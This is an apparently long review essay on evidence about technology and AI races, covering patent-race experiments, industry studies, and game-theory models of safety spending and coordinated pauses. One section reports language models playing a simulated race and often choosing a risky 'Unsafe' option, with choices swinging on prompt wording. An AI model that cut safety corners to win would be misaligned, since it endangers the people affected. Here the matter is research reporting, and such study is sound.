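Kassab and Xie (2025), in *Dynamic Patent Races with Absorptive Capacity*, tested a race similar to the one in which a follower can catch up by a hidden double step. They paid 94 people to race in pairs to 16 points of knowledge. The winner got 20 units of experimental money, the loser got nothing, and players who tied shared the prize. In each round, a player could buy nothing, one point for 0.2 units or two points for 0.8. If both players bought something, each received a free point to represent what companies learn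 from each other's research. Everyone ran ten races against changing opponents, with some races starting level and others giving one player a lead of two or four points.

In theory, a follower two or more points behind should quit at once, and the leader should then finish at the cheap pace. Players who are level should both buy two points every round. At moderate gaps, people did this:

| Position at the start of the round | Bought nothing | Bought one point | Bought two points |
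|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points behind | 53% | 16% | 31% |
| 3 points behind | 33% | 21% | 47% |
| 2 points behind | 21% | 18% | 61% |
| 2 points ahead | 3% | 24% | 73% |
| 3 points ahead | 3% | 53% | 44% |
| 4 points ahead | 4% | 45% | 51% |

Followers two points behind kept paying about four times out of five. They nearly always gave up once they were five or more points behind. On average, players who were level bought about 1.7 points a round, leaders 1.5 and followers 0.9. This order matched the theory, but the followers' amounts did not.

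The rules explain much of why few followers chose the moderate effort, so the result supports the all-or-nothing claim less than it appears to. A follower who buys one point a round only keeps pace with a leader who does the same, while a follower who buys two may draw level. Full effort also cost little. In a short race that began with a two-point gap, a follower could lose at most 1.6, so an 8% chance of winning the 20 outright would have covered the cost. Players who started ahead won about 95% of their races, so most followers probably paid a little too much for their chance. The pairs as a whole did worse, wasting between 6% and 20% of what they could have earned together in races with unequal starts, where the theory predicts no waste.

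Behaviour moved closer to the theory in the second half of each session, so some of the early persistence was probably due to inexperience. Followers also invested more after a round in which both players had received the free point. Kassab and Xie take this as a sign that learning from a rival encourages research. But players received the free point only when both had invested, so the followers who received it were also people already inclined to keep investing.

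That race involved no luck, because each payment bought a fixed number of points. Zizzo (2002), in *Racing with Uncertainty: A Patent Race Experiment*, had 36 people play the uncertain race of Harris and Vickers, in which a follower should try less hard than the leader. Leaders did not invest more than followers who were a moderate distance behind, and the race did not become one-sided as the gap widened. Tied players spent more near the end, as the model predicts, but investment tended to rise with progress anyway. Zizzo concluded that the theory had only limited support. With 36 people, though, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference between leaders and followers.

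Kassab and Xie describe two further experiments. Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo (2010) studied races that never end and found that people reacted less to changes in the rules than the standard theory predicts. A version of the theory in which people make mistakes, but costly ones less often, fitted their behavior better. In a 2018 experiment by Philippe Aghion and others, stiffer competition in the product market led companies that were level to invest more and laggards to invest less, which is the discouragement effect.

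Overspending is common in contest experiments. The laggards in the best-of-three races of Mago and colleagues overspent too, and Dechenaux, Kovenock and Sheremeta reviewed the wider research in a 2015 survey. Some people may overspend because they enjoy winning or dislike sitting idle while somebody else plays. Kassab and Xie's participants earned an average of C$29.48 for about two hours, including a C$10 show-up fee, and nobody could bet their savings. These experiments show that people stay in races they should leave, but not whether anyone would risk a whole company to do so.

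### Falling behind and cutting corners

A laggard can also try to catch up by taking risks. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited people online, paired them and asked each to run a company developing a technology. In every round, each player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100, and if the two were tied, they split it.

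Each Unsafe choice added to a player's risk of losing everything, though the risk applied only to players who won or tied. For a player who chose Unsafe in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Choosing it half the time halved the risk.

The experiment's rules imply the following average earnings for someone who makes the same choice throughout a race of average length, nine rounds.

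| Maximum risk | Both Safe | You Unsafe, rival Safe | Both Unsafe | You Safe, rival Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At a maximum risk of 10%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% or 90%, a player who had to choose Safe every round or Unsafe every round should match the rival. But players could also mix Safe and Unsafe rounds, and a single Unsafe round would win the whole prize against a rival who always chose Safe. In the 90% group, that round would add only about 10% risk over nine rounds. A lead of half a step is worth 100, which makes the contest as decisive as an all-pay auction.

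Fernández Domingos and Han had registered two main predictions before they collected any data. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and they expected people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict their behaviour. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers then added the 10% group, whose members chose Unsafe somewhat more often than the others. (One caption in the paper has this difference the wrong way round, to judge by the test statistics and the signs in the regressions.)

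The researchers then searched the results for other patterns. A pattern found this way is more likely to be chance than one predicted in advance. Their regressions covered 2,888 decisions by 338 people and estimated how two circumstances changed the odds of an Unsafe choice. A positive coefficient means more Unsafe choices, and a p-value below 0.05 is the usual standard for taking a result seriously.

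| Regression | Rival chose Unsafe last round | Each step further ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 0.863 (p < 0.001) | 0.106 (p < 0.1) |
| Simple, allowing for the player's first choice | 0.832 (p < 0.001) | 0.065 (not significant) |
| With interactions | 0.640 (p = 0.001) | −0.238 (p = 0.113) |
| With interactions, allowing for the player's first choice | 0.607 (p = 0.002) | −0.296 (p = 0.048) |
| The type of model registered in advance | 0.282 (p = 0.057) | −0.286 (p = 0.064) |

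The evidence for the response to the rival is firmer. Its coefficient of 0.607 multiplies the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.8. But in the type of model that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered, the effect is less than half as large and narrowly misses statistical significance.

The evidence for the effect of falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is much weaker. In the simple regressions, players who were ahead were if anything more likely to choose Unsafe, the opposite of the claimed effect. The coefficient on being ahead turns negative only in the regressions with interactions, where it applies to rounds after both players chose Safe. After both chose Unsafe, the coefficients in the fullest regression add up to about +0.2, so being ahead again goes with more Unsafe play. Unsafe choices also push a player into the lead, so it is hard to tell whether position affects choices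 or choices affect position. Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading the estimates as cause and effect.

The rules also gave laggards a reason to take risks that real laggards may not have. A player who finished behind could not suffer a setback, so anyone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe without expecting a penalty. An AI company that skips its tests can have an accident whatever its position in the race. On balance, the experiment is consistent with Liu's model, in which the follower gambles before giving up, but it adds only weak support.

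### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had seven AI language models play the same two-player game. They compared 60 records of play from each model with those of 340 people.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
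| People | 56% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 73% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | Between 73% and 83% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83% |

People's play ranged almost all the way from cautious to reckless, while most of the models stayed within a narrow range. Pham and colleagues sorted play in the first five rounds into eleven common patterns and found that people used all eleven. GPT-5-nano's play fell into three mostly safe patterns 95% of the time, and Claude Opus 5's always fell into two. Averaging across risk levels can also hide abrupt changes in play. Claude Opus 5 chose Unsafe in nearly every round when the maximum risk was 10% and in almost none when it was 90%, which is sensible against a rival who does the same.

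Being behind had no consistent effect. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 19.7% of the time when leading and 33.1% when last. When the instructions described the company's executive as a keen risk-taker, the order reversed, to 63.2% when leading and 50.2% when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal occurs because Unsafe choices put players in front, a problem that also affects the human data. The instructions mattered far more than position. Switching from the most cautious description of the executive to the boldest raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. Among people, the earlier measure of risk attitude was almost unrelated to how they played.

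It isn't clear that the models understood the race. Pham and colleagues tested the comprehension of Qwen2.5-7B, a small model outside the seven. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22% of the time and the expected payoff 17% of the time. Five of the seven models in the table are also small or fast versions of their makers' products. A company that used such models to predict its rivals' behavior could get almost any answer by rewording the question.

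### Races in the patent office

On February 14, 1876, Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray both filed papers for a telephone. Thompson and Kuhn (2017), in *Does Winning a Patent Race lead to more follow-on Innovation?*, looked for similar races among American patents issued between 1998 and 2012. When an application claims something that an earlier application already describes, the examiner rejects the claim and cites the earlier one. The patent office keeps new applications secret for 18 months, and Thompson and Kuhn count the pair as a race if the second was filed while the first was still secret. Hill and Stein later used scientists' hidden database entries in much the same way.

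In April 2005, for example, Cardiac Pacemakers applied for a patent on a way to track nervous system activity. Eight months later, Pacesetter filed an overlapping application for an implantable heart stimulator. Both companies got patents, but the examiner refused part of what Pacesetter had asked for.

By this method, 10–11% of patents were in races. The share ranged from 4.9% in biotechnology to 15.7% in computing. Of the applicants who lost, 67% still received a patent, though a narrower one. The other third abandoned their applications, as did about 12% of winners.

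To estimate the effect of winning itself, Thompson and Kuhn looked at pairs filed within six months of each other, where something as trivial as a lawyer's illness could have decided the order. Winners were 11% more likely to do related research afterwards and did 14% more of it. Thompson explained in an account published by MIT Sloan that losers more often worked around the winner's patent, for instance by finding another technical way to do the same job. At a 2019 conference, the two summed up the contrast with theory as "Winner Takes More". Knowledge from a lost race evidently kept some value, as in Doraszelski's model.

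Winning a single race made no visible difference to a company's total research spending or profits. The largest companies win many races and lose about as many, so it would be hard to call most of them leaders or laggards overall.

These records are little help in learning how companies act when they know they are behind. The losers filed their applications while the winners' were still secret, so many did not know that anyone was ahead, and some may not have known there was a race. Thompson and Kuhn also point out that their method misses any competitor who dropped out very early. The records do rule out the models' most pessimistic prediction, that a tiny lead always makes the other competitors quit. If it did, hardly any pairs would have filed at about the same time.

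### Drug companies' cash and disk drives

A drug patent shuts out rivals far more completely than most patents do, so drug development comes closer to a winner-takes-all race. Schroth and Szalay (2010), in *Cash Breeds Success*, studied American drug patents awarded from 1975 to 1999. In their model, a company short of cash has to raise money from investors who can't check how hard it is working. The investors demand a share of the prize, so the company has less to gain and tries less hard.

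The records fitted this prediction. On average, a company was more likely to win a patent if it held more cash, and less likely if its rivals held more. Its total assets generally mattered more than its cash, although cash had become just as important by the late 1990s. A shortage of cash acts much like the laggard's higher unit cost in the contest models.

Schroth and Szalay had no list of the companies that tried and failed, because a patent names only the winner. They used each company's earlier patents to estimate which ones had probably been racing, and left out those with very little chance of winning, assuming they would have quit. That assumption may well be right, but it means the study can't test whether hopeless laggards quit.

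Makers of computer disk drives behaved quite differently. In *An Empirical Exploration of a Technology Race*, Lerner (1997) compared each company's drives with the best in the industry by how much data they could store in a given area. Companies behind the leader were more likely to improve their drives than the leader was. The pattern was weaker among companies that made drives for their own use and when many new companies were entering the industry, conditions in which a manufacturer would worry least about any particular rival.

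Several things could explain why trailing companies did more. As Schroth and Szalay note, any company that improved its disk drives could profit from doing so, even if it wasn't first. It may also be easier to reach a standard that somebody else has already shown to be possible. Leaders also risked losing sales of their old drives to their new ones, which economists call cannibalization. Igami (2013) studied the same industry from 1981 to 1998 and found that cannibalization explained at least 51% of the delay between newcomers and established manufacturers in introducing new products. The established manufacturers were slower even though they had lower costs and strong reasons to move first. Established companies aren't always technical leaders, so Igami's result can't fully account for Lerner's, but it suggests that a laggard with no old product to protect may gain more from an improvement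 than the leader would.

### Near the frontier and far behind it

*The Effects of Entry on Incumbent Innovation and Productivity* (Aghion, Blundell and colleagues, 2009) provides the best industrial evidence on how the size of the gap matters. The researchers followed 5,161 British business establishments in 180 industries from 1987 to 1993, when many foreign companies were opening new plants in Britain. Most of these companies probably used the best technology available. The researchers measured how far behind each British industry was by comparing its output per worker with that of the same industry in the United States.

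Foreign companies may avoid opening plants in industries where local businesses are strong. Aghion and colleagues therefore focused on changes in entry that resulted from political decisions, such as the European single market, British privatisations and rulings by the competition authority. They then estimated how productivity growth in existing businesses changed when the share of an industry's jobs in newly arrived foreign companies rose by half a percentage point, a typical variation in their data.

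| Position of the British industry | Change in existing businesses' annual productivity growth |
|---|---|
| Close to the American level | +2.0 percentage points |
| At the median distance | +0.7 percentage points |
| Far behind | −0.6 percentage points |

Only businesses close to the frontier could hope to survive by innovating. Patenting followed the same pattern in a separate set of 174 companies, so the faster growth didn't come only from copying the newcomers. The arrival of new British companies, which were less likely to have the latest technology, had no clear effect.

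The fall of 0.6 points is modest compared with average growth of 1.1% a year, and looks more like the discouragement effect than companies giving up en masse. Other things being equal, industries that were further behind also tended to grow faster, presumably because they had more to catch up on. But productivity is a result of effort, not a direct measure of it. The gap is also measured for whole industries, so even the best company in Britain can belong to an industry far below the American level.

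### The laggards that leave no trace

Industrial records contain mostly the laggards that stayed in the race, and they probably stayed because their prospects were better than average. A closed business has no productivity growth to measure. A company that abandons a project in its first year files no patent, and the US patent office never publishes an application withdrawn early enough.

Suppose 100 companies fall behind. Eighty have a 2% chance of catching up and quit at once, while twenty have a 30% chance and carry on. A researcher who finds only those twenty will see about six succeed and may conclude that a laggard has a 30% chance of catching up. If all 100 had carried on, only about eight would have succeeded. The eighty may have been right to quit, and advice based on the other twenty would have led them to waste their money.

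The missing companies can also make laggards look more extreme than they were. A company that invests in stages and stops early has made a partial investment, but if it leaves no patent or product, it looks as if it never entered the race. The big winners and the expensive failures remain visible, so people who learn about technology races from business history will tend to find that companies either went all in or stayed out.

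Kassab and Xie's experiments avoid this problem because the data include every round in which a follower bought nothing. But participants in a two-hour session have little else to do with the time, whereas a company that quits a race can use its money and staff elsewhere. Laboratory results therefore probably overstate how often laggards persist, and company records overstate it because they omit companies that quit.

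### Where the evidence conflicts

In most of these studies, competitors that are slightly behind tend to stay in and sometimes match the leader, while those far behind cut back or leave. In Kassab and Xie's races, competitors two points behind behaved very differently from those five points behind, and behaviour also differed greatly between the two ends of the range in British industry. Nobody has worked out how either scale translates into months of AI progress, so a company half a year behind can't use these results to tell whether it is slightly or far behind.

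The studies disagree about whether a close follower tries harder than the leader. It did in disk drives, it did not in Kassab and Xie's laboratory, and in Zizzo's experiment the two were about equal. The value of second place probably explains part of the difference, since a disk-drive maker could sell an improved product without being first, while the loser in Kassab and Xie's race got nothing. That can't be the only reason, because Zizzo's followers tried about as hard as leaders in a model built around winning. But they had a chance of a lucky advance, which Kassab and Xie's followers lacked. Anyone applying these results to another race should first find out whether its followers can earn anything without winning and whether they can advance by luck.

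There is much less evidence to compare on safety. The industrial studies measured patents, storage density and productivity, none of which would show whether a company had skipped a safety test. The evidence here that laggards cut corners comes from one experiment with people, in which the results change sign from one regression to the next, and from language models whose behavior reverses when the instructions change. A better test would need records of what AI companies checked before each release, collected while the laggards were still in business.

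## Does spending on safety lose the race?

A competitor has to decide how many resources to commit and how to divide them between safety and speed. The safety share is the part it spends on safety, and under premise 4, that part contributes nothing to the race. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies that invest heavily in reducing risk may be at a disadvantage, and one that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to less careful rivals.

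A company may never benefit from winning the race if its AI causes a disaster. Safety spending can therefore make winning more valuable even while making it less likely, and whether the spending is worthwhile depends on which effect is larger.

### Two equal rivals

Suppose two companies have already committed equal resources to a race in which winning is worth 100 and losing is worth nothing. If neither spends anything on safety, each has an even chance of winning, and the winner has a 20% risk of a disaster that makes the prize worthless. One company considers moving 10% of its resources from speed to safety, which would cut its risk to 10% if it won. Its rival will spend nothing on safety. The company chooses once, before the race, whereas companies in models such as *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) can pause along the way.

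Without a safety share, the company's expected gain is 50% × 80% × 100, or 40. With a safety share, it puts 90 units of effort into speed against its rival's 100, and Tullock's formula gives the following results.

| Decisiveness r | Chance of winning with a 10% safety share | Expected gain with it | Expected gain without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.4% | 42.6 | 40 |
| 2 | 44.8% | 40.3 | 40 |
| 3 | 42.2% | 37.9 | 40 |
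| 5 | 37.1% | 33.4 | 40 |

Spending on safety is worthwhile if r is below about 2.1. In a raffle, where r is 1, the company's chance of winning falls by less than 3 percentage points, and the prize is much more likely to survive. When r is 5, its chance of winning falls by nearly 13 points, which outweighs the better odds that the prize survives.

The value of second place can reverse that answer. Suppose the loser keeps L if the winner avoids a disaster and nothing otherwise. At an r of 5, the company expects 40 + 0.4L without the safety share and about 33.4 + 0.5L with it. Spending on safety is worthwhile again once L is more than about 64, because the company then gives up less by losing. If the rival's disaster left the loser unharmed, an L of about 51 would be enough, so a shared hazard makes it harder to justify falling behind a reckless rival.

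A disaster may also do far more harm than destroying the prize. If each company would lose a further 177 or more in a disaster, spending on safety is worthwhile at an r of 5 even when second place is worth nothing.

The example probably overstates how much safety spending slows a company, because it assumes that 10% fewer resources for speed means 10% less effort. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, assumes instead that a laboratory needs four times the computing power to double its pace of research. Losing 10% of its computing power would then slow its research by only about 5%. In the example, this has the same effect as reducing r from 5 to 2.5, so spending 10% on safety brings 39.1, almost as much as the 40 from spending nothing on it. A laboratory can also keep its research at full speed by taking the computing power from its customers, though it then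 loses revenue.

The company may also have chosen the wrong amount to spend on safety. Suppose every 10% of its resources moved to safety halves the remaining risk. With r at 2.5, a 10% share is too large, but a share of about 3% raises the expected gain slightly, from 40 to 40.3. With r at 1, the best share is about 13%. Spending nothing on safety is best only when r is above about 3.5, and even that assumes that second place is worthless and that the loss from a disaster is no larger than the prize.

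### How much safety can a leader afford?

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a model of races to build AI that many later models build on. Each team has a fixed capability and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is also its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival, and this payoff is the value of second place.

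If the teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 0.5, for example, the leader's safety level is 0.6. To overtake it, the laggard would have to cut its own safety below 0.3, so winning would be worth less than 0.3 to it. Letting the leader win gives the laggard a 60% chance of an outcome worth 0.5, for an expected value of 0.3, so it has no reason to overtake. If the leader raised its safety level to 0.7, the laggard could win with a safety level of almost 0.4, while losing would be worth only 0.35, so it would overtake.

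A leader that is far enough ahead can therefore be careful even if its rival is not, contrary to the argument about America and China that Thompson described. The same lead also lets the leader take more safety precautions when the laggard is less concerned about losing.

Armstrong and colleagues derived formulas for the overall risk of disaster. The table gives the resulting risk for a race in which the teams' capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so a team can make up for any lack of skill by dropping all its precautions.

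| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows every team's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These races all become more dangerous when there are more teams or more enmity between them. Teams are safest when they don't know anyone's capabilities, including their own, because a team that knows it is weak takes more risks to compensate.

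Because the highest score always wins, a tiny cut in safety can decide the race. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the model and found that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, as in the example with two companies. They also found that information about rivals can reduce the danger, because states that learn they are far apart in capability compete less, or increase it, because states that learn they are close cut their precautions to win. Unless the race is highly decisive, the first effect is stronger, so states that can see each other's capabilities run less risk than states that know only their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues quote Albert Einstein, who regretted his part in starting the American atomic bomb project and said he would have done nothing had he known Germany would fail to build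 a bomb.

### When a laggard uses a risky technology

A competitor that is behind may be able to use a dangerous technology before anyone understands it well. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that can each deploy a technology now, at some risk to both, or wait until they know how to make it safer.

In a simpler version, suppose the leader is certain to win safely if the laggard does nothing. Winning is worth 100, and a disaster leaves both with nothing. If the laggard deploys now, it has a 30% chance of winning and a 20% chance of causing a disaster. The remaining 50% of the time, its attempt fails and the leader wins. The laggard should then deploy only if second place is worth less than 60 to it. If it were further behind, with a 5% chance of winning and the same risk of disaster, it should deploy only if second place were worth less than 20.

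A laggard is therefore most likely to take the risk if it is fairly capable and would hate to lose. Stafford and colleagues found the same in their fuller model, where a laggard cuts corners on safety if it is hostile to the leader and close behind, but not if it is far behind or only moderately hostile. The danger falls if the laggard catches up. They doubt that Britain would take such a risk to catch up with a new American weapon, but think Russia might. The experiments described in the last section give this only weak support.

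Safety research can backfire in such a race. In the simpler version, suppose research cuts the risk of disaster from 20% to 10%, while the laggard's chance of winning stays at 30%. The laggard should now deploy if second place is worth less than 75. A laggard that values second place at 70 would have waited before the improvement but will deploy after it, which creates a 10% risk where there was none. In one of the numerical examples by Stafford and colleagues, the laggard holds back if deploying its most powerful version carries a risk above about 17%, and the leader also holds back if the risk is above about 20%. Making the technology slightly safer can lead both to stop holding back. But once the technology is safe enough, further improvements always reduce the total risk.

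### More rivals

In the model in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, each firm gives a smaller share of its resources to safety as more firms enter the market. Adding rivals to the two-company example shows why. At an r of 1.5, spending 10% on safety is worthwhile for a company with one or two equal rivals, but not with three or more. With one rival, the company's effort is half the total, so cutting it also shrinks the total, and the company's share of the total falls only a little. With many rivals, the total hardly changes, so the company's share falls by almost as much as its effort does.

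In that model, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also raises the risk if the market is crowded. With few firms, however, the risk can fall because firms spend some of the extra resources on safety, so a limit on computing power might do harm.

Wioletta Dziuda, one of the economists who built the model, explained in UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* why firms in a crowded market keep racing even when AGI has a negative expected value. A catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it joined the race, so the firm may as well join and hope to win.

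### Prisoner's dilemmas and stag hunts

That reasoning holds only if a firm's own restraint does little to prevent the catastrophe. The earlier example of two companies, with an r of 5 and second place worth nothing, can show when this is the case. Each company now chooses between a 10% safety share and none, and the table gives one company's expected gain.

| Choices | Disaster costs only the prize | Disaster also costs each company 100 | Disaster also costs each company 200 |
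|---|---|---|---|
| Both spend 10% on safety | 45 | 35 | 25 |
| It spends nothing, rival spends 10% | 50.3 | 34.0 | 17.7 |
| It spends 10%, rival spends nothing | 33.4 | 17.1 | 0.8 |
| Both spend nothing | 40 | 20 | 0 |

When the only loss from a disaster is the prize, the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company does better by spending nothing on safety, whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if they each spent 10% than if they each spent nothing. A promise to be careful gives little assurance, because either company would gain by breaking it.

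When a disaster costs a further 100, the game becomes a stag hunt, named after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only by working together but can each catch a rabbit alone. A company now prefers safety if its rival is careful (35 against 34) but not if its rival is reckless (17.1 against 20). The game is stable when both companies are careful and when both are reckless, so each company needs confidence in the other more than a way to punish cheating. At a further cost of 200, safety is the better choice whatever the rival does. The game is a stag hunt for extra costs between about 84 and 177.

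A higher probability of disaster can have the same effect as a higher cost. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers two countries that can build superintelligence or refrain. A country that expects the other to refrain should build only if

(chance of success) × (value of winning) > (chance of disaster) × (cost of disaster)

If a disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the expected harm equals the expected gain when the chance of disaster is 10%. Above that threshold, the countries' situation changes from a prisoner's dilemma to a stag hunt. If a disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1%.

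The harm of losing to the other country doesn't appear in this formula, so it can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it does affect how much the countries need to trust each other. Suppose winning has a payoff of 100, a disaster has a payoff of -900 and a 20% chance of happening, and two countries that both build are equally likely to win. If losing has a payoff of 0, a country should refrain from building if it thinks the other is at least 29% likely to do the same. If losing has a payoff of -100, that threshold rises to 44%.

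In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) found a similar crossover for two countries that can accelerate or keep to a safer pace. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the country that builds it first and 20 to the other, and a country that accelerates alone raises its chance of being first from 50% to 70%. Accelerating then gains it 20% of the 80-point difference, or 16. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if acceleration adds less than 16 to each one's expected losses from a disaster, and in a stag hunt if it adds more.

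In this model, though, both countries accelerating remains stable no matter how bad a disaster would be. Abraham and colleagues assume that one accelerating country creates the entire risk, so the second can't reduce it by holding back. In the example with two companies, a careful company makes the world safer whenever it wins, so safety is worthwhile even against a reckless rival if a disaster would be bad enough. Whether it can be rational for one competitor to be cautious therefore depends partly on assumptions about the source of the danger.

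### Models with only two choices

The choices a model allows can also predetermine its answer. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state can either race, with a 15% risk of disaster if it wins, or pause, with no risk. A state that pauses can still win, so pausing is closer to extreme caution than to quitting.

Roussel and colleagues describe four possible worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. Trust is a stag hunt, in which each state does best by matching the other's choice. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races. Their formulas show how Subversion arises. Suppose winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing, and the leader would win 90% of the time if both states made the same choice. If the leader pauses and the laggard races, the laggard's chance of winning rises from 10% to 33%. If a disaster costs 200, the states' expected payoffs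 are as follows:

| Choices | Leader expects | Laggard expects |
|---|---|---|
| Leader pauses, laggard races | 57 | 18 |
| Both race | 47 | −22 |
| Both pause | 90 | 10 |

The leader does better by pausing if the laggard races, and the laggard does better by racing if the leader pauses. With such a large lead, both states race if the harm from a disaster is less than about 97, and both pause if it is more than about 370. If the states are equally matched, the game is a stag hunt when the harm is between about 160 and 890.

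Roussel and colleagues limited the choices to two to reflect how governments decide, but they accept that a third, continuing with more attention to safety, might be best in a narrow "Goldilocks-zone". Extending their formula to intermediate levels of safety suggests that this example lies in such a zone. If the laggard races, the leader does best by accepting a risk of about 4%, which gives it an expected value of 58.5, compared with 56.8 from pausing. The gain is small, but it shows that pausing was best only because the model excluded this option.

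Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker result from a different restriction. Two players can each deploy AGI, and Tan assumes that whoever comes second gets approximately nothing. Suppose deployment costs 10 and has an 80% chance of going well, and each player would lose 100 in a disaster. The player who deploys first expects 80% of the AGI's value, minus the 10 for deployment and 20 for the risk of disaster. The player who comes second also loses 20 to the risk, so deploying first is better whenever the AGI is worth more than 12.5, however bad a disaster would be. But the first player expects a profit only if the AGI is worth more than 37.5. Between those values, each player deploys at an expected loss for fear that the other will. Tan calls this range the suicide region, and it widens as the disaster gets worse.

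This region disappears if the second player receives enough of the AGI's value. In this example, a 40% share would put both thresholds at 62.5, and nobody would deploy at a loss. If a disaster caused a loss of 1,000, the required share would rise to about 49%, but an equal split is always enough. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the prize, along with penalties for deploying an AGI without a safety certificate. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum question the assumption that the second player gets almost nothing, since they doubt that a winner could dominate everyone else.

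The risk also cancels out because the calculation compares deploying now with watching a rival deploy now, at the same risk. It leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys for another year while safety research continues. Tan acknowledges that a leader who could verify that its rival was far from ready would again weigh the risk in the ordinary way. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, found that competition can make firms deploy too early, but can also make them wait too long, because each hopes to learn from its rival's experiment.

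### When the players disagree about the risk

The race is a stag hunt only if both countries see it as one. Suppose again that winning is worth 100, losing is worth nothing and a disaster is worth -900, but one country puts the chance of disaster at 20% and the other at 5%. The second country expects to gain 50 by building alone, so it will build whatever the first one does. The first expects to lose 100 by building alone, but it can see that the second will build, and it would rather have an even chance of winning than none. Both therefore build, even though only one of them thinks the risk is low. The same can happen when both put the chance at 20% but each suspects the other of putting it at 5%.

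This is a strong objection to the more hopeful models. Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries see the risks alike, and they list this as a limitation of their model. Leaders of AI companies do appear to disagree about the risks. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reports that Amodei and Musk have put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% or more, while Altman has said only that it is "not zero". They may also disagree about how much winning is worth. One reader of the post replied that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning far above the usual figures.

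Competitors can also disagree about which of them is safer. In Tan's example, suppose a player believes that its own AGI would have a 90% chance of going well and its rival's only 80%. Deploying first then seems to save it 10 in expected losses, which covers the cost of deployment, so it would deploy even a worthless AGI to keep its rival from going first. Tan calls this extra incentive the saviour premium. The reasoning is sound if the belief is true, but both players can believe they are the safer one, and at least one of them must be wrong.

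Disagreement about the risk is less of an obstacle to modest spending on safety than to a mutual pause. In the example with two companies, if r is 1 and the only loss in a disaster is the prize, a company that believes in the 20% risk gains by spending 10% on safety whether its rival does the same or spends nothing, so it doesn't have to persuade anyone. If there was never any risk, its caution will have lowered its chance of winning by 2.6 percentage points.

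## When can competitors slow down together?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, somebody asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would support a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) start from this exchange and ask what makes such an agreement so hard.

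In most of the last section's models, competitors choose only once. Real competitors can watch each other and adjust, so one can slow down on condition that the others do too. Whether that works depends on how dangerous the race is, how quickly each learns what the others are doing, and how much each trusts the others to respond.

### Stopping for good

In *Racing to Ruin*, two companies develop a technology at the same fixed speed, and each decides when to stop. A company that stops can't restart, because it loses the people and equipment it would need. Progress raises a company's own profits and lowers its rival's. As long as either company is developing, both face the risk of a disaster that would end all their profits. Once both have stopped, the risk is gone and they keep selling what they have built.

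Suppose another year of work would raise a company's profits by 30% if its rival stopped, with 10 points coming from better products and 20 from customers taken from the rival. The yearly risk of disaster starts at 5% and grows by about 65% a year, so it reaches 30% after 3.6 years. Until then, a company gains more than it risks by continuing. If the companies can see each other perfectly, neither continues past that point, because a company that stops then knows its rival will notice and want to stop too.

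By Fudenberg and Koh's formulas, a company whose rival never started would stop after 2.8 years, and two competitors always continue for at least that long. Competition therefore adds at most ten months in this example, and the race still ends.

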